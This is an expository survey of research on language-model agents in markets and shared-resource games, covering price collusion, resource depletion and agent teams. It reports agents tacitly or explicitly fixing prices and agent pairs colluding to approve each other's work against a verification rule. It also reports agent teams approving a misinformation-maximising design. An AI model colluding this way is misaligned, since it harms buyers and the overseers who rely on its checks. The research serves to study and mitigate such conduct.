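A language model can set a price immediately from a short instruction and a table of recent sales, whereas Q-learning sellers need hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice before they settle on one. Results from testing one model with one prompt, perhaps against a copy of itself, often fail to carry over when the prompt, the data or the competitors change.

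### Two prompts, different prices

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested two GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92. Each run lasted 300 rounds. In every round, each agent received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past rounds, plus the notes it had written in the previous round. It was not told how demand depended on price, and it could communicate with its rival only through prices.

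Both prompts told the agents to maximise long-run profit. The first added that they "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second suggested trying risky or aggressive prices and said that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Neither mentioned collusion or retaliation. Each prompt was run 21 times. Over the last 50 rounds, prices were above the competitive level with both prompts, but much higher with the first. In many runs with the first prompt, profits were close to the monopoly level, and some prices exceeded the monopoly price. The 2026 version of the paper reports that the main findings also hold for newer models.

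Agents with the first prompt wrote more often in their notes about avoiding price wars. To test whether these notes affected prices, the researchers restarted finished runs from an earlier round, replacing an agent's notes with text expressing concern about a price war. The resulting prices were significantly higher.

In practice, the sellers retaliated only mildly. With the first prompt, if a rival's price was lower by 0.10, the seller's next price was lower by only about 0.01 on average. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners, by contrast, responded to a price cut by pricing even lower. The expectation of a price war may have kept GPT-4's prices up more than its rival's actions did.

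*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The first prompt again produced higher prices, with 76% of runs ending above the competitive price. With the second prompt, only 29% of runs did, and the average price was below the competitive level. A company that tested the second prompt on DeepSeek-V3.1 would have concluded that the prompt was safe, although it had led to high prices with GPT-4.

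### A tournament of standard learners

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, began with seven standard learning programs in a very competitive market, because high prices would be less surprising if every learning program produced them. The market is again Bertrand competition, with two sellers, a cost of 0.10 per unit, 1,000 buyers who will pay up to 0.36, and 21 possible prices in steps of 0.013.

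If both sellers charge $k$ steps above cost, each earns $500k\times0.013$. A seller who undercuts by one step earns $1000(k-1)\times0.013$, which is more only if $k>2$. The competitive prices are therefore the three lowest: 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126.

Each learner played against every other learner and a copy of itself, and each pairing played ten runs of 10 million rounds. The learners included Exp3, regret matching, follow the regularized leader, and a version of fictitious play that gives recent rounds more weight. They also included PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that optimises long-run reward, and UCB, which picks the price with the highest average profit so far plus a bonus for prices it has rarely tried.

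Of the 28 pairings, 25 ended in the competitive range. The exceptions were UCB against itself (0.93), PPO against fictitious play (0.46) and UCB against PPO (0.25), on a scale where 0 is cost and 1 is the price ceiling. PPO optimises for the long run but usually ended up competing, so a long-run objective isn't enough to keep prices high.

UCB's regret guarantee assumes that each price has a fixed distribution of profits, which isn't true when the rival is also learning. UCB also doesn't randomise, so two copies probably rarely discover what undercutting would earn, as with the identical pricing algorithms in the previous section. Each copy earned about 121 a round and could have earned roughly 108 more by undercutting the other's recorded prices, which an audit of regret would have detected.

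Learners can take a long time to reach the competitive outcome. Pairs with full feedback settled within 10,000 rounds, but pairs in which neither learner had full feedback took a median of 600,000.

### What the model sees

Bichler and colleagues then let Gemini 3 Flash set prices in the same market, in two ways. A *raw-history seller* chose a price every round after reading the record of the last 100 rounds, including its rival's prices. A *summary seller* decided only every 25 or 50 rounds. It saw a summary of how each of its own prices had performed, but not its rival's prices, and assigned probabilities to the 21 available prices. Each round, a program drew the seller's price from those probabilities.

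Two raw-history sellers kept prices high, leaving buyers with 15% of the gains from trade. Two summary sellers using the same underlying model quickly lowered their prices to the competitive range, and buyers kept 95%.

To find out which difference mattered, the researchers changed one feature at a time in Calvano and colleagues' market, where sellers given raw histories charged about the monopoly price. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices high. Either hiding the rival's prices or replacing the raw history with a summary roughly halved the markup over the competitive price. The full summary set-up reduced it to 13% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. These sizes are rough because each variant had only five runs and the results varied widely. The models also discussed the rival in only 3–6% of their notes with summaries and hidden prices, compared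 with 96–99% with raw histories and visible prices.

A simple rule reproduces much of the summary seller's behaviour. It favours prices that have recently been profitable, penalises those above the price it has used most, and otherwise stays close to its recent choices. When this rule replaced the model in simulations, its final price differed from the model's by 0.020 on average. The rule does not guarantee low regret, and some sequences of rival prices would make its total regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

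Firms could still profit from using such a seller. Over 2,000 rounds against Exp3, PPO, UCB and a swap-regret learner, it earned 71–72% of the combined profit, mostly by undercutting rivals that were still far from converging.

A raw-history seller's performance also depends on its opponent. One opponent followed a fixed rule, raising its price a step after a round with a sale and lowering it a step after a round without one. The language model matched this opponent's price from round 3, and both reached the price ceiling by round 21. But against a fast learner with full feedback, the same kind of seller earned only 29% of the profit over 300 rounds, because the learner kept its price a step or two lower.

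### One seller holds the price up and another undercuts it

One run paired a raw-history seller with a summary seller that updated every round and could also see its rival's price. For the last 100 rounds, the raw-history seller charged the ceiling of 0.36. The summary seller matched it two thirds of the time and otherwise charged one step less, 0.347, winning the whole market in those rounds. It earned 66% of the profit. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern anchor-and-harvest, because one seller anchors the price high and the other harvests sales by charging slightly less. Prices in these mixed pairings therefore didn't simply end up halfway between the two earlier results.

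The anchor earned about 87 a round. Against the same recorded prices, it could have earned nearly 247 by always charging slightly less than 0.347. The undercutting seller earned about 169 and also had regret, but less. The anchor would therefore do worse in an audit based on regret, even though it earned about half as much as its rival.

When the researchers hid the anchor's price from the summary seller, prices cycled instead. The summary seller learned from its own sales that high prices still worked and followed the anchor's price up. The anchor occasionally undercut it to win back customers, then returned to a high price. The average market price fell to 0.26, but the summary seller's share of the profit rose to 71%. Hiding prices had reduced the markup when the sellers were identical, but here the price stayed well above the competitive range.

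Adding sellers had no consistent effect either. Three-seller markets that mixed both kinds ended near the competitive price. Three raw-history sellers averaged 0.26, while four reached the ceiling and stayed there. A second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, also kept prices high, but turning on its reasoning changed the profit split. Without reasoning, a raw-history seller and a seller that read summaries but named a single price split the profit equally. With medium reasoning, the raw-history seller took 96%. Each of these mixed markets ran only once, so it is unclear how often these outcomes occur.

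### Markets that mix models from different companies

Copies of one model might collude simply because they process information in similar ways. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents each maximise their own profit and pay the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One had argued in round 1 that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without a direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

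Anthropic attributes this to agents acting similarly when they share a model and a situation. The agreed minimum prices are clear evidence of collusion. The matching prices are weaker evidence, because competing sellers with equal costs would also end up charging the same price, and Anthropic doesn't report how high the prices were.

If similarity between models causes collusion, mixing different models should reduce it. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this with four sellers in a larger version of Calvano and colleagues' market, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four companies, with reasoning at its lowest setting: Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek Flash with thinking off, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano at "minimal". Lee ran 11 combinations of these models 20 times each, with 200 rounds per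 run. The collusion index is again 0 at competitive profits and 1 at monopoly profits.

| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
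| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Claude and Gemini markets captured 79% and 72% of the possible gain from monopoly pricing, and DeepSeek markets captured 24%. GPT markets captured none of it because in most runs prices drifted far above the monopoly level and drove customers away, not because the sellers competed. The mixed market, with one seller of each model, captured a similar share, but its average price was 1.41, compared with 2.62 in the GPT markets. An index based only on profit therefore can't distinguish a market that serves buyers well from one where prices are so high that customers leave.

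Opening prices explain many of the other results. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50. Prices then usually fell for about 30 rounds, and after that both models mostly stopped reacting. Four of the 20 Gemini markets stayed at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit, yet the agents described this as stable cooperation. In mixed markets, Gemini's high opening price tended to leave all sellers at a higher price, and Gemini with Claude was the most collusive combination.

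In 54 of 60 mixed markets, two GPT sellers were enough to keep the market from settling. They kept moving their prices slightly towards their rivals' prices, their rivals responded, and the adjustments never ended. Of the 120 markets without GPT, 102 settled.

The models that raised prices didn't profit most from doing so. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and that small difference gave DeepSeek sellers an index of 0.87 and Gemini sellers 0.59. The gap persisted because, after round 30, Gemini sellers that were undercut lowered their price in the next round only 22% of the time. Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. An investigator who looked for the most profitable firm would find one that had followed price cuts, while the firm that set the high price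 had gained less.

### Whether differences between sellers protect buyers

On average, Lee's mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than markets where every seller used the same model. The clearest exception was the market with one seller using each model. The effects of particular pairs are uncertain because none remained statistically significant after a correction for testing seven mixtures.

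Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They used a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and varied what the sellers wanted and could see. Their predictions come from a standard model in which sellers keep prices high until someone undercuts, then charge the competitive price forever. Let a seller earn $C$ a round while prices are high, $D$ in the round when it undercuts, and $N$ once prices are competitive. If its rival notices the cut with probability $\rho$, undercutting doesn't pay as long as the weight on next round's profit, $\delta$, satisfies

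$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{D-C}{D-C+\rho\,(C-N)} .$$

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs $D=3$, $C=2$ and $N=1$, the threshold is 1/2 if the rival always notices and 2/3 if the rival notices half the time. Both sellers must meet the condition, so one impatient or poorly informed seller can make high prices unsustainable.

| Two sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Both patient | 22% |
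| Both impatient | about 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One unable to see its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Language model and adaptive Q-learner | 8% |
| 32-billion and 14-billion-parameter models | 21% |

These results are weaker evidence for the benefits of diversity than they seem. The mixed-patience pair's markup was 10%, close to the 11% average of the two matched pairs (22% and 0%), so impatience lowered prices but the difference in patience added almost nothing. The data-access comparison didn't include a pair in which both sellers lacked the data, so it can't separate the effect of unequal information from the effect of less information. Bichler and colleagues found that prices also fell when neither seller could see the other's prices.

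Combining models of different sizes barely changed prices, and the larger model tended to lead. This agrees with Lee, as does *Institutional AI* (2026), which found about as much collusion in pairs of models from different companies as in pairs of the same model, in markets where sellers choose quantities. The two sets of results are compatible because sellers with different goals or less information may charge less, but using different brands of model can't be relied on to lower prices.

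Keppo and colleagues also report that adding sellers breaks up collusion, with markups of 36%, 11% and 3% for three, four and five sellers. But they calculated all three markups from the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47. The competitive price is about 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five, so the markups should be about 46%, 23% and 15%. Prices fell as the fourth and fifth sellers joined, but stayed well above the competitive level.

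*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) gives a theoretical argument against relying on a shared model. It analyses two sellers who use the same pretrained model, which its developer retrains periodically. Infrequent retraining on large batches of data can make collusion more likely, because larger batches average out the random fluctuations that might otherwise lead the sellers to compete.

### Attempts to bring prices down

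Garra tried three remedies on DeepSeek-V3.1, using the prompt that had led to higher prices. The figures show the average price on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

| Remedy | Position of the average price |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| Warning in the prompt that someone is monitoring the market | 0.24 |
| Penalty that builds up while prices are too high | 0.08 |
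| Extra seller with random prices | −0.37 |

The penalty worked even though the agents never learned its formula. They saw only lower profits, and their notes showed no clear sign that they recognised a regulator. The extra seller had the largest effect, pushing prices below the competitive level for the new market. But it also took customers from both agents, so it changed the market as much as it regulated it. Each result comes from only seven runs.

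Evidence is mixed on whether prompts can prevent collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion, while *Institutional AI* found that a ban in the prompt failed but external enforcement worked. An instruction is easy to add, but a regulator would still have to check the resulting prices.

### Collusion that outlasts its reward

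Removing the incentive may not be enough once agents have a history together. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied this in pairs of agents that checked each other's coding work. Agents were allowed to approve work only after reading its complete log, but the log never fit into the messages they could send, so they should have rejected everything. However, a reward for correct verdicts made approval attractive, and pairs learned to approve each other's work based on short summaries.

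Cahyono saved each pair's history after its second mutual approval and continued from that point under different conditions. After a notice that the reward had stopped, pairs of GPT-6 Luna agents still approved each other's work in 56% of episodes, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite pairs in 97% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash pairs in 100%. Pairs that had never received a reward did so in 0%. Erasing both agents' memories ended the behaviour, but erasing only part of them often didn't.

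Replacing one agent was also only a partial remedy. Without the reward, the newcomer always followed the rule, but its experienced partner often kept breaking it. With the reward still in place, the two agents often went back to approving each other's work, even when the newcomer was a different model. The most reliable remedy was to let the agents send complete logs. They then rejected nearly all the faulty work that Cahyono had planted, as fresh agents did.

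This is a milder kind of collusion than price-fixing. Nobody could both follow the rule and approve good work, so accepting a summary was a sensible adaptation. In a further test, GPT-6 Luna agents never lied to an auditor to protect their partners.

It is also unclear whether high prices would persist in the same way. In Cahyono's small pricing experiment with GPT-6 Luna, three of five markets became collusive. Replacing a seller usually disrupted the pattern, but by raising prices, because new sellers started near the highest price allowed. Because the newcomers didn't compete by default, the experiment couldn't distinguish lasting collusion from a general tendency to start high.

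### From small models to real markets

A few inexpensive models in a simple market are enough to disprove the general claims that separate sellers reach high prices only when instructed to collude, and that a model's behaviour against copies of itself determines its behaviour among different models. Because costs and demand are known, researchers can also calculate exactly how far prices are from the competitive level, which is rarely possible in a real market.

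The percentages and rankings are much less likely to carry over. Lee's sellers used almost no reasoning, and two of the four models opened at the same price every time. A stronger model might work out that 3.00 was too high, or be better at holding a profitable price. Who profited changed when GPT-5.6 Terra used reasoning, so the direction of any change is hard to predict. Lee expects the ranking of models to become outdated quickly.

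The markets also leave out inventories, customers who search for bargains, shops with thousands of products, and managers who overrule the software. Most runs lasted a few hundred rounds, too few to show what happens when slower learning rules have time to adapt.

Firms have already begun to use these systems. Keppo and colleagues cite a small shop where Anthropic let Claude set prices, and Delta Air Lines' announcement that it uses generative AI for some domestic fares. They consider such uses too recent to have produced large-scale public data. Bichler and colleagues recommend testing the whole pricing system against varied competitors and recording individual prices over time, because the same average price can come from a stable high price or from one seller repeatedly undercutting another.

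## Many language-model agents sharing a resource

Unlike sellers who gain at their customers' expense by keeping prices high, agents that overuse a fishery, an energy reserve or a server mostly harm one another. Economists call these common-pool resources. Everyone in a group can use them, but what one user takes is no longer available to the others. Each user is tempted to take more, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and the damage builds up because the next harvest grows from what is left.

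### Earlier experiments

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents with deep Q-learning, which replaces the table used by Q-learning sellers with a neural network. In a game called Gathering, two agents collect apples that grow back after a while. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for some time. Hits earn no reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. Agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful.

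Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering, because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In Wolfpack, where two agents earn more by hunting together, larger networks made them more cooperative, because joint hunting was the harder skill. A more capable learner can therefore be better or worse for the group, depending on the game. In Gathering, agents that gave more weight to future rewards also fired at rivals more often, probably because removing a rival brings rewards only later.

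In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) put language models in this setting using a simulation called GovSim. In one scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double in number, up to that limit. The agents can therefore catch 10 tons each per month indefinitely, which adds up to 120 tons over a year. If they empty the lake in the first month, they get 20 tons each and nothing afterwards.

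Most of the 15 models tested used up the resource almost immediately. The best, GPT-4o, sustained it for the full year in 53% of runs, and in 33% when a greedy newcomer joined after three months. Letting agents talk between catches helped sustain the resource, as did prompting them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. The equality score was much less informative about whether the resource would last. Claude 3 Haiku scored 91 out of 100, close to GPT-4o's 94, because its agents divided their catch evenly, even though they never got past the first month.

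### A stock that grows back

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, use a resource game that is simple enough to work out by hand. A stock $S_t$, such as the timber in a forest, starts at its maximum, $k$. In each round, each of $n$ players either shows restraint and takes $S_t/(2n)$, or extracts intensively and takes $S_t/n$. If $n_c$ players show restraint, the stock left after the harvest is

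$$S'_t=\frac{n_c}{2n}\,S_t,$$

and it then grows to

$$S_{t+1}=\min\Bigl(S'_t+2S'_t\bigl(1-S'_t/k\bigr),\ k\Bigr).$$

If everyone shows restraint, the group takes half of the full stock, and the rest grows back to $k$ by the next round. If everyone extracts intensively, nothing is left after the first round.

Now suppose that half the players extract intensively throughout.

| Round | Stock | Harvest | Total so far | Total with full restraint |
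|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00k | 0.75k | 0.75k | 0.50k |
| 2 | 0.63k | 0.47k | 1.22k | 1.00k |
| 3 | 0.42k | 0.31k | 1.53k | 1.50k |
| 4 | 0.29k | 0.22k | 1.75k | 2.00k |
| 5 | 0.21k | 0.16k | 1.91k | 2.50k |

The mixed group is ahead of a fully restrained group for three rounds and behind from the fourth. After 20 rounds, the length of the game in the study, it has harvested 2.3k, compared with 10k for the restrained group. When the stock is small, whatever remains after a harvest roughly triples. The stock can therefore survive in the long run only if each harvest leaves more than a third of it, which requires more than two thirds of the players to show restraint.

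Over 20 rounds, an intensive player in the mixed group collects less than a third of what each member of a fully restrained group gets. Comparisons within the mixed group still make the intensive players look successful, because each takes exactly twice as much as a restrained player in every round. If we calculate ordinary regret with the stock at its actual level in each round, the intensive players have none, while a restrained player's regret equals its entire harvest.

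Whether one player can do anything about this depends on the group's size. The next table shows a player's total harvest over 20 rounds in a group of four if everyone does the same thing throughout.

| Others who show restraint | Harvest with restraint | Harvest with intensive extraction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.50k | 2.88k |
| 2 | 1.44k | 0.78k |
| 1 | 0.39k | 0.39k |
| 0 | 0.19k | 0.25k |

If exactly two of the others limit their extraction, the player does much better by doing the same, because its choice decides whether the stock survives. A player that extracts intensively in that position has no ordinary regret but a large policy regret, because its extraction shrinks later harvests.

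In a group of 64, each player has little influence on the others. If half the group extracts intensively, an intensive player who switched to restraint would lose nearly half its harvest. If the other 63 all show restraint, a single intensive player nearly doubles its harvest and reduces each of the others' harvests by about 1.5%. Policy regret therefore doesn't reveal the problem in large groups, even though a large group as a whole loses just as much as a small one.

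### Strategies written by language models

Willis and colleagues asked three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into code. They prompted for either a Collective attitude, with words such as "altruistic", or a Selfish one, with words such as "self-interested". Each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games. The code plays without further calls to the model, so simulating hundreds of agents takes little compute. Developers can also read a strategy before anyone uses it.

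In the second game, a public goods game, each player either keeps 1 or contributes it, and the game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the group. In the third, a threshold game, everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes, and players who don't contribute also keep 1. Players in all three games see only how many others cooperated in the previous round. Welfare is measured from 0% for the lowest possible total payoff to 100% for the highest.

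They first mixed each model's own Collective and Selfish strategies in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. In the public goods game, groups made up mostly of GPT's Selfish strategies came close to the worst possible result. The most typical of these strategies never contributes in the first round, and later contributes only after at least half of the others have done so for two rounds in a row. A group of its copies therefore never starts to cooperate.

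Results from small groups could also be misleading. Gemini did well in the resource game in groups of four, whatever the mix of attitudes. But even a group of 64 made up entirely of its Collective strategies reached only 50%.

### Users who copy better-paid peers

The researchers then simulated 512 users who each choose a model and an attitude. In every generation, users play in randomly formed groups. Each user $i$ then looks at one random peer $j$ and copies that peer's model and attitude with probability

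$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\pi_j-\pi_i)}},$$

where $\pi$ is a user's total payoff on a scale from 0 to 1. This is mild pressure, since a peer who did better by 0.1 is copied 52.5% of the time and an equally successful peer 50%. There are also occasional random changes. The table shows the averages for the last 100 of 2,000 generations.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
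|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Threshold | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The 23% in the threshold game is no better than the other two figures for large groups. Scores are measured from the worst possible result, in which 31 players contribute, one too few to reach the threshold, and give up their money for nothing. A group of 64 would therefore score 24% if nobody contributed, so large groups almost never reached the threshold.

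Copying leads to these results because it spreads the strategies of whoever earns more than others, even if everyone earns little. In a group where only some users show restraint, a user who compares payoffs with a neighbour will tend to copy the intensive extractor. Comparisons between groups can have the opposite effect, since members of a restrained group earn far more than anyone in a group that has used up its stock, but this requires groups that differ. If half of all users are Collective, about one in 16 random groups of four consists entirely of Collective users. With groups of 64 this practically never happens, and nearly all groups have a similar mix, so copying depends mainly on payoff differences within groups.

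Willis and colleagues suggest that this competition between groups is the likely reason small groups do better, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. When they raised the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, which averages out the luck of landing in a good group, welfare and the share of Collective users barely changed. A player's influence on its own group also matters. In a group of four, one player's restraint can save the stock, and one more contributor can lead strategies that respond to others to keep contributing.

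More cooperation can lower welfare. In the threshold game, 32 contributors out of 64 are enough, and every further contributor gives up 1 without helping anyone, so welfare is only 75% if all 64 contribute. GPT's Collective strategies contributed in 91% of the situations the researchers tested, and mixed groups did best when only about half of their members were Collective. Excess contributions also make it easy for Selfish strategies to spread. While contributions are safely above the threshold, a user who stops contributing earns more and harms nobody, so others copy them until the group falls below the threshold.

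The attitude in the prompt also predicts the result imperfectly. In the resource game with groups of four, when the researchers made users respond four times as strongly to payoff differences, the share of Collective users fell from 56% to 12%, but welfare rose from 91% to 94%. Most users had switched to Gemini's Selfish strategies, which manage the resource well in small groups.

The gap between small and large groups remained whether users responded more or less strongly to payoffs, but the exact percentages depend on other features of the setup. The experiments used inexpensive models that did little reasoning, players had only two actions, and nobody could communicate or rewrite a strategy during a game. Real users also have habits and switching costs, and they may care about more than payoffs. Willis and colleagues therefore present the results as a sign of risk rather than a forecast.

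### Scarce energy and computing power

Self-interest doesn't always favour using up a resource. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of one model each manage a household or business that produces surplus electricity by day and needs power at night. They can store energy privately, add to a shared reserve, cut their own demand, or draw on the reserve. Each copy is instructed to keep its own supply running and cannot communicate with the others. The reserve renews itself fastest at an intermediate level, as a fish population does.

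The researchers kept demand fixed and varied how fast the reserve could renew. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than the maximum renewal rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, all three drew too much. Early requests averaged 1.21 times the maximum renewal rate, about enough to meet all demand. By rounds 5 to 7, the reserve had fallen below the level at which it renews fastest, and the agents then had less power for themselves.

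To check whether the depletion was avoidable, the researchers calculated what ideal decision-makers would do under the same conditions. A planner maximising the whole group's benefit preserved the reserve, and so did four purely self-interested users if they valued each round's supply at 95% of the previous round's. Self-interested users who cared less about the future depleted it, much as the language models did. The models behaved as if they were impatient, although a model's request for power on any single night would look reasonable.

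In other cases, the system's rules do reward taking too much. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), five agents share a server with a capacity of 20 teraflops (a unit of computing speed). Each agent requests between 2 and 8 teraflops. If the total request $X$ is above 20, the server multiplies every request by $(20/X)^2$.

If all five agents request 4, each gets 4. If one of them requests 8 instead, it gets $8\times(20/24)^2\approx5.6$ and the others get about 2.8. If all five request 8, each gets only $8\times(20/40)^2=2$. Whatever the others do, an agent gets the most computing power by requesting 8, so this is a prisoner's dilemma with five players. The drop from 4 to 2 is partly due to the server's rule. If the server divided its capacity in proportion to requests, each agent would still get 4 when all of them requested 8.

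Huang and colleagues compared three prompts. One put the agent's own task first, one put staying within capacity first, and one gave both goals without ranking them. Agents wasted more capacity when told to put their own task first than under the other two prompts, but none of the prompts prevented overuse. Some agents kept their requests high and left others to cut back, even though all of them saw reports of the wasted capacity after every round. The experiment was small, with five rounds per run and three runs per prompt.

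### Showing agents what their peers do

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) tested whether agents cooperate better when they can see one another's behaviour. It used ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, in six games of 20 rounds. By default, each agent saw its own history and a summary of the group's last result. The researchers then added links, each of which let one agent see another's past actions but not its payoffs. With 90 links, every agent could see the past actions of all the others.

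| Game | Welfare with no links | Welfare with all 90 links |
|---|---|---|
| Trying an unknown option that may benefit all | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Guessing numbers that must add up to a target | −8,640 | −5,665 |
| Stag hunt, which pays off only if all join | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| Public goods | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Public goods with a threshold | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| Going to a bar that is pleasant unless crowded | 192 | 125 |

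More information tended to raise welfare in the first two games, where what is good for an agent is also good for the group, and had no clear effect in the stag hunt. It tended to lower welfare in the last three, where an agent's interests conflict with the group's. In the public goods game, where agents could contribute up to 20 tokens a round, the welfare figures imply that average contributions fell from about 13 tokens when no agents were linked to about 6 when all were. Agents could see the group's total contribution even without links, so the drop came from seeing what individual peers gave.

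Unlike the 512 users, who knew what their peers earned, these agents copied others' actions without seeing the resulting payoffs, and in the public goods game low contributions spread. This difference also affects which networks work best. With 40 links, splitting the agents into two clusters joined by a single bridge gave the lowest welfare in all three games with conflicting aims, 13–33% below the best arrangement. Research on human cooperation suggests that clustering helps, because cooperators in a cluster get higher payoffs and others copy them, but this benefit disappears if agents copy whatever is common around them.

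Information can still help in a congestion game. In the two-road experiments, GPT-5.4 mini agents had shorter trips when they received the previous day's travel times. These agents learned about the roads, whereas the agents deciding whether to go to the bar learned what particular peers had done.

The pattern across six games is suggestive but rests on one small model and one congestion game. The researchers also adjusted the payoffs in pilot runs so that information could make a difference. Welfare changed unevenly within individual games. In the threshold game, it fell, recovered almost completely at 70 links, and then dropped to its lowest point at 90. This may be because information both spread free-riding and helped agents coordinate to reach the threshold.

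### Teams that share a goal

Groups can also behave differently from their members when the members neither compete nor learn between rounds. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 one-off tasks. Each team shared one goal and divided the work between roles, such as manager and specialist. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) would not call such a team a society, because its members have no goals of their own.

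Ten tasks involved writing a business proposal for a situation modelled on a real US enforcement case, such as one in which a bank could raise its profits through discriminatory lending. The other two were software projects. One team had to build a news recommender that maximised views, using data in which false stories got more views. The other had to design a low-cost policy for treating possible sepsis patients, where cutting costs meant missing cases. Shen and colleagues scored each result for business success and for ethics. An AI grader judged the proposals by the principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, and the software was scored by the share of false stories or missed cases.

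On a scale from 0 to 1, proposals from teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored 0.55 higher on business goals and 0.48 lower on ethics than proposals from single agents. Single agents refused more tasks, and a refusal counted as perfectly ethical, but this explained only about 22% of the ethics gap. Human raters who didn't know the source of a proposal also rated the single agents' proposals more ethical, by 0.72 to 0.38.

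The transcripts suggest that dividing the work caused much of the difference. A single agent saw the whole problem and always considered ethics explicitly. In a team, an agent that was asked only for financial projections or a web search did that task and left the wider consequences to others. Some agents objected, but colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Reviewers did little to correct this. In one run of the news project, an agent proposed a method that maximised misinformation, and a second agent approved it even though it had written a more balanced one itself.

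The gap varied by model and task. With the later Claude Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared for the business proposals and the sepsis policy. In the news project, Opus 4.5 recommended less misinformation than Opus 4.1 both alone and in a team, but its gap was as large as Opus 4.1's. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap, though GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both settings and GPT-5-mini often failed to follow the instructions for working in a team.

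## Learning rules and rewards designed for total welfare

An agent that learns only from its own payoff gets no information about how its choices affect the other agents' payoffs. A designer who controls all the agents, such as the operator of a wind farm, can score each agent on something other than its own payoff. Alternatively, the designer can keep the payoffs and change the learning rule so that the agents reach the highest total payoff, even though each still sees only its own.

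### The difference reward

Let $G$ be the total that the designer cares about. The difference reward for agent $i$ is

$$D_i=G(\text{all agents})-G(\text{all agents without }i).$$

If only agent $i$ changes its action, the second term of $D_i$ stays the same because it describes a world without agent $i$. This means $D_i$ and $G$ change by the same amount, so agents scored this way are playing a potential game with $G$ as the potential.

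On Pigou's two roads, the difference reward works like a toll. Suppose there are ten drivers and $k$ of them take the narrow road, which then takes $k/10$ hours. The wide road always takes an hour, so the total is $k^2/10+(10-k)$ hours. Removing one driver from the narrow road reduces the total by

$$\frac{k^2-(k-1)^2}{10}=\frac{k}{10}+\frac{k-1}{10}.$$

The first part is the driver's own trip and the second is the delay to the other drivers on that road. The fifth driver on the narrow road adds 0.9 hours to the total and a sixth would add 1.1, while each driver on the wide road adds 1. If drivers are penalized for all the time they add, five take each road. The total is then 7.5 hours, the lowest possible, compared with 10 hours when everyone takes the narrow road.

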